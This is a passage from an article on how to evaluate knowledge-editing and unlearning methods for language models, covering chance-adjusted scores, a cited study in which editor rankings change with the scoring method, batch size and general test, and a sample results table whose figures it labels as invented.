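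*Modeling LLM Unlearning as an Asymmetric Two-Task Learning Problem* (2026) uses the raw share, reporting an unlearned model's MMLU score of 57.4 as 96.0% of the original 59.8. Subtracting chance accuracy from both scores lowers this to 93%. The drop is much larger for a weaker method in the same comparison, whose score of 26.7 is 45% of the original before the subtraction and only 5% after it.

Rescaling also magnifies sampling error. With about 400 questions, AlphaEdit's 7% has a 95% interval from roughly −5% to 18%, so the model may have kept nothing. Rescaling is useless when the base model scores close to chance, because the denominator is then close to zero. The formula may also need a different $c$ if the evaluator looks for the answer in generated text.

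### How the choice of test reorders editors

So far, only the way of combining the scores has changed. Pohl, Ploner and Akbik (2025), in *Towards a Principled Evaluation of Knowledge Editors*, investigated how far the ranking of editors depends on the scores themselves. They edited GPT-J and GPT-2 XL using 2,048 examples from each of zsRE, CounterFact, MQuAKE and RippleEdits. Two of the four editors, MEMIT and LoRA, changed the models' weights. Of the two that did not, one put every edit in the prompt and the other retrieved only the four edits closest to the question.

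They scored the same edited models by token accuracy under teacher forcing, by comparing the probabilities of two answers, and by searching 20 generated tokens for an accepted answer. These are the results for GPT-J on CounterFact, with 16 edits at a time:

| Editor | Token accuracy | Probability comparison | Match in generated text |
|---|---|---|---|
| All edits in the prompt | 0.391 | 0.794 | 0.511 |
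| Four closest edits in the prompt | 0.365 | 0.800 | 0.505 |
| LoRA | 0.356 | 0.688 | 0.442 |
| MEMIT | 0.312 | 0.866 | 0.462 |
| None | 0.095 | 0.614 | 0.200 |

MEMIT ranked first by the probability comparison (CounterFact's standard score), third by generated text and last by token accuracy. Most other rankings stayed the same when the scoring changed, but the size of the differences changed. On MQuAKE, MEMIT's token accuracy was barely above that of the unedited GPT-J (0.211 against 0.204), while its score on generated text was about three times GPT-J's (0.153 against 0.050).

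On RippleEdits, the unedited models had the best scores on generated text, 0.543 for GPT-J and 0.562 for GPT-2 XL. An unedited model gets the benchmark's preservation questions right by design, so an average over all the questions can favor a model that was never edited.

Pohl and colleagues also varied the number of edits in a batch from 1 to 2,048. The first three columns below give token accuracy for GPT-J on zsRE. The last gives its accuracy after 2,048 edits on LAMBADA, a test of predicting a passage's final word, on which the unedited model scored 0.683:

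| Editor | 1 edit | 64 edits | 2,048 edits | LAMBADA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All edits in the prompt | 0.695 | 0.771 | 0.502 | 0.638 |
| Four closest edits in the prompt | 0.695 | 0.733 | 0.746 | 0.660 |
| LoRA | 0.763 | 0.757 | 0.686 | 0.474 |
| MEMIT | 0.726 | 0.731 | 0.735 | 0.668 |

A different editor performs best at each batch size. Putting all the edits in the prompt stops working when they no longer fit, because the system cuts off the excess. LoRA performs best with a single edit, but in large batches it does by far the most damage to general performance. Pohl and colleagues tuned its settings for batches of 16, so tuning them separately for each size might have improved its results.

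The choice of general test mattered too. On most of the tasks they tried, the edited and unedited models barely differed. Only LAMBADA and HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most plausible continuation, showed clear differences between the editors. An evaluator who ran only the other tasks might have concluded that all the editors were harmless.

Finally, they compared string matching with human judgments of whether the first answer in each 64-token output was correct. In 150 of the 200 examples, at least one editor's output matched an accepted answer only in the second half of the text. String matching rarely rejected a correct answer once the text was at least 10 tokens long, but it accepted more wrong ones as the text grew beyond about 30 tokens. In one case, the expected answer to where Alcide De Gasperi worked was "Rome". The model answered that he worked in the Italian Parliament, but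 string matching accepted the output because it later gave Rome as his birthplace.

Such accidental matches can affect the ranking. Longer outputs raised the score for retrieving four edits more than the score for putting all the edits in the prompt, probably because retrieval produced more false matches. At 24 tokens, string matching agreed with the human raters on 88% to 92% of answers, depending on the dataset. A language model with 32 billion parameters did slightly better as a judge (90% to 96%), and one with 7 billion did much worse (63% to 76%). With 200 examples, the larger judge's small advantage over string matching could be due to chance.

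The study tested only four editors on two models that were old and small by 2025, so its rankings are weak evidence of how current methods compare. It is better evidence that a ranking from one dataset, score and batch size may not hold when one of these changes.

### A model results table

Repeating an experiment doesn't always measure its uncertainty. Anand notes that MEMIT and AlphaEdit give identical results on every run unless the order of the edits changes. In *KLOD*, three runs with different shuffling gave a locality of 46.51 with a standard deviation of 1.98, but all three used the same 3,000 edits, so the standard deviation doesn't include variation from the choice of facts. For unlearning, results also vary with the starting model, so *On the importance of multiple training seeds for evaluating machine unlearning* (2025) argues for testing on several starting models trained in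 the same way.

The table below shows how a paper could report one editor. The numbers are invented percentages, and each range covers three orders of the same 1,000 edits:

| Test | Base model | 100 edits | 1,000 edits | Random noise of equal size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edited questions, newest 100 | 2 | 91 (89–93) | 84 (78–88) | 2 |
| Rewordings, newest 100 | 3 | 78 (75–80) | 66 (59–71) | 3 |
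| Earlier edits still working | – | 97 (96–98) | 71 (60–79) | – |
| Correct answers kept, neighbouring subjects | 100 | 97 (96–98) | 88 (83–91) | 99 |
| Correct answers kept, edited subjects | 100 | 84 (81–86) | 69 (62–74) | 99 |
| MMLU accuracy | 65.0 | 64.6 (64.2–64.9) | 61.0 (58.2–62.9) | 64.9 |
| MMLU, share kept above chance | 100 | 99 (98–100) | 90 (83–95) | 100 |
| School maths problems | 58 | 57 (56–58) | 46 (39–50) | 58 |
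| Old answers back after undoing 100 edits | – | – | 82 (77–86) | – |
| Other edits still working after that | – | – | 93 (90–95) | – |

Readers can apply their own limits to a table like this. Someone who needs the model to keep at least 95% of its correct answers about neighbouring subjects could accept this editor for 100 edits but not for 1,000. Someone who also needs it to keep 90% of its answers about the edited subjects couldn't accept it for either number of edits. A table for unlearning would replace the rows on edited questions with scores on the forget set, under adversarial questions and after retraining.

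Alongside the table, a report should state:

- the exact version of the base model;
- the method's settings, and how the researchers chose them;
- the prompts, the scoring method, and where the evaluator cut off the answers;
- the number of edits, the number of facts per update, and the order of the edits;
- every score separately at each checkpoint, with the formula and weights behind any summary;
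- an interval for each score, and the number of questions and runs behind it;
- the results of the controls, including a second test of the unedited model;
- what a rollback restored and what it broke, or that nobody tested one.
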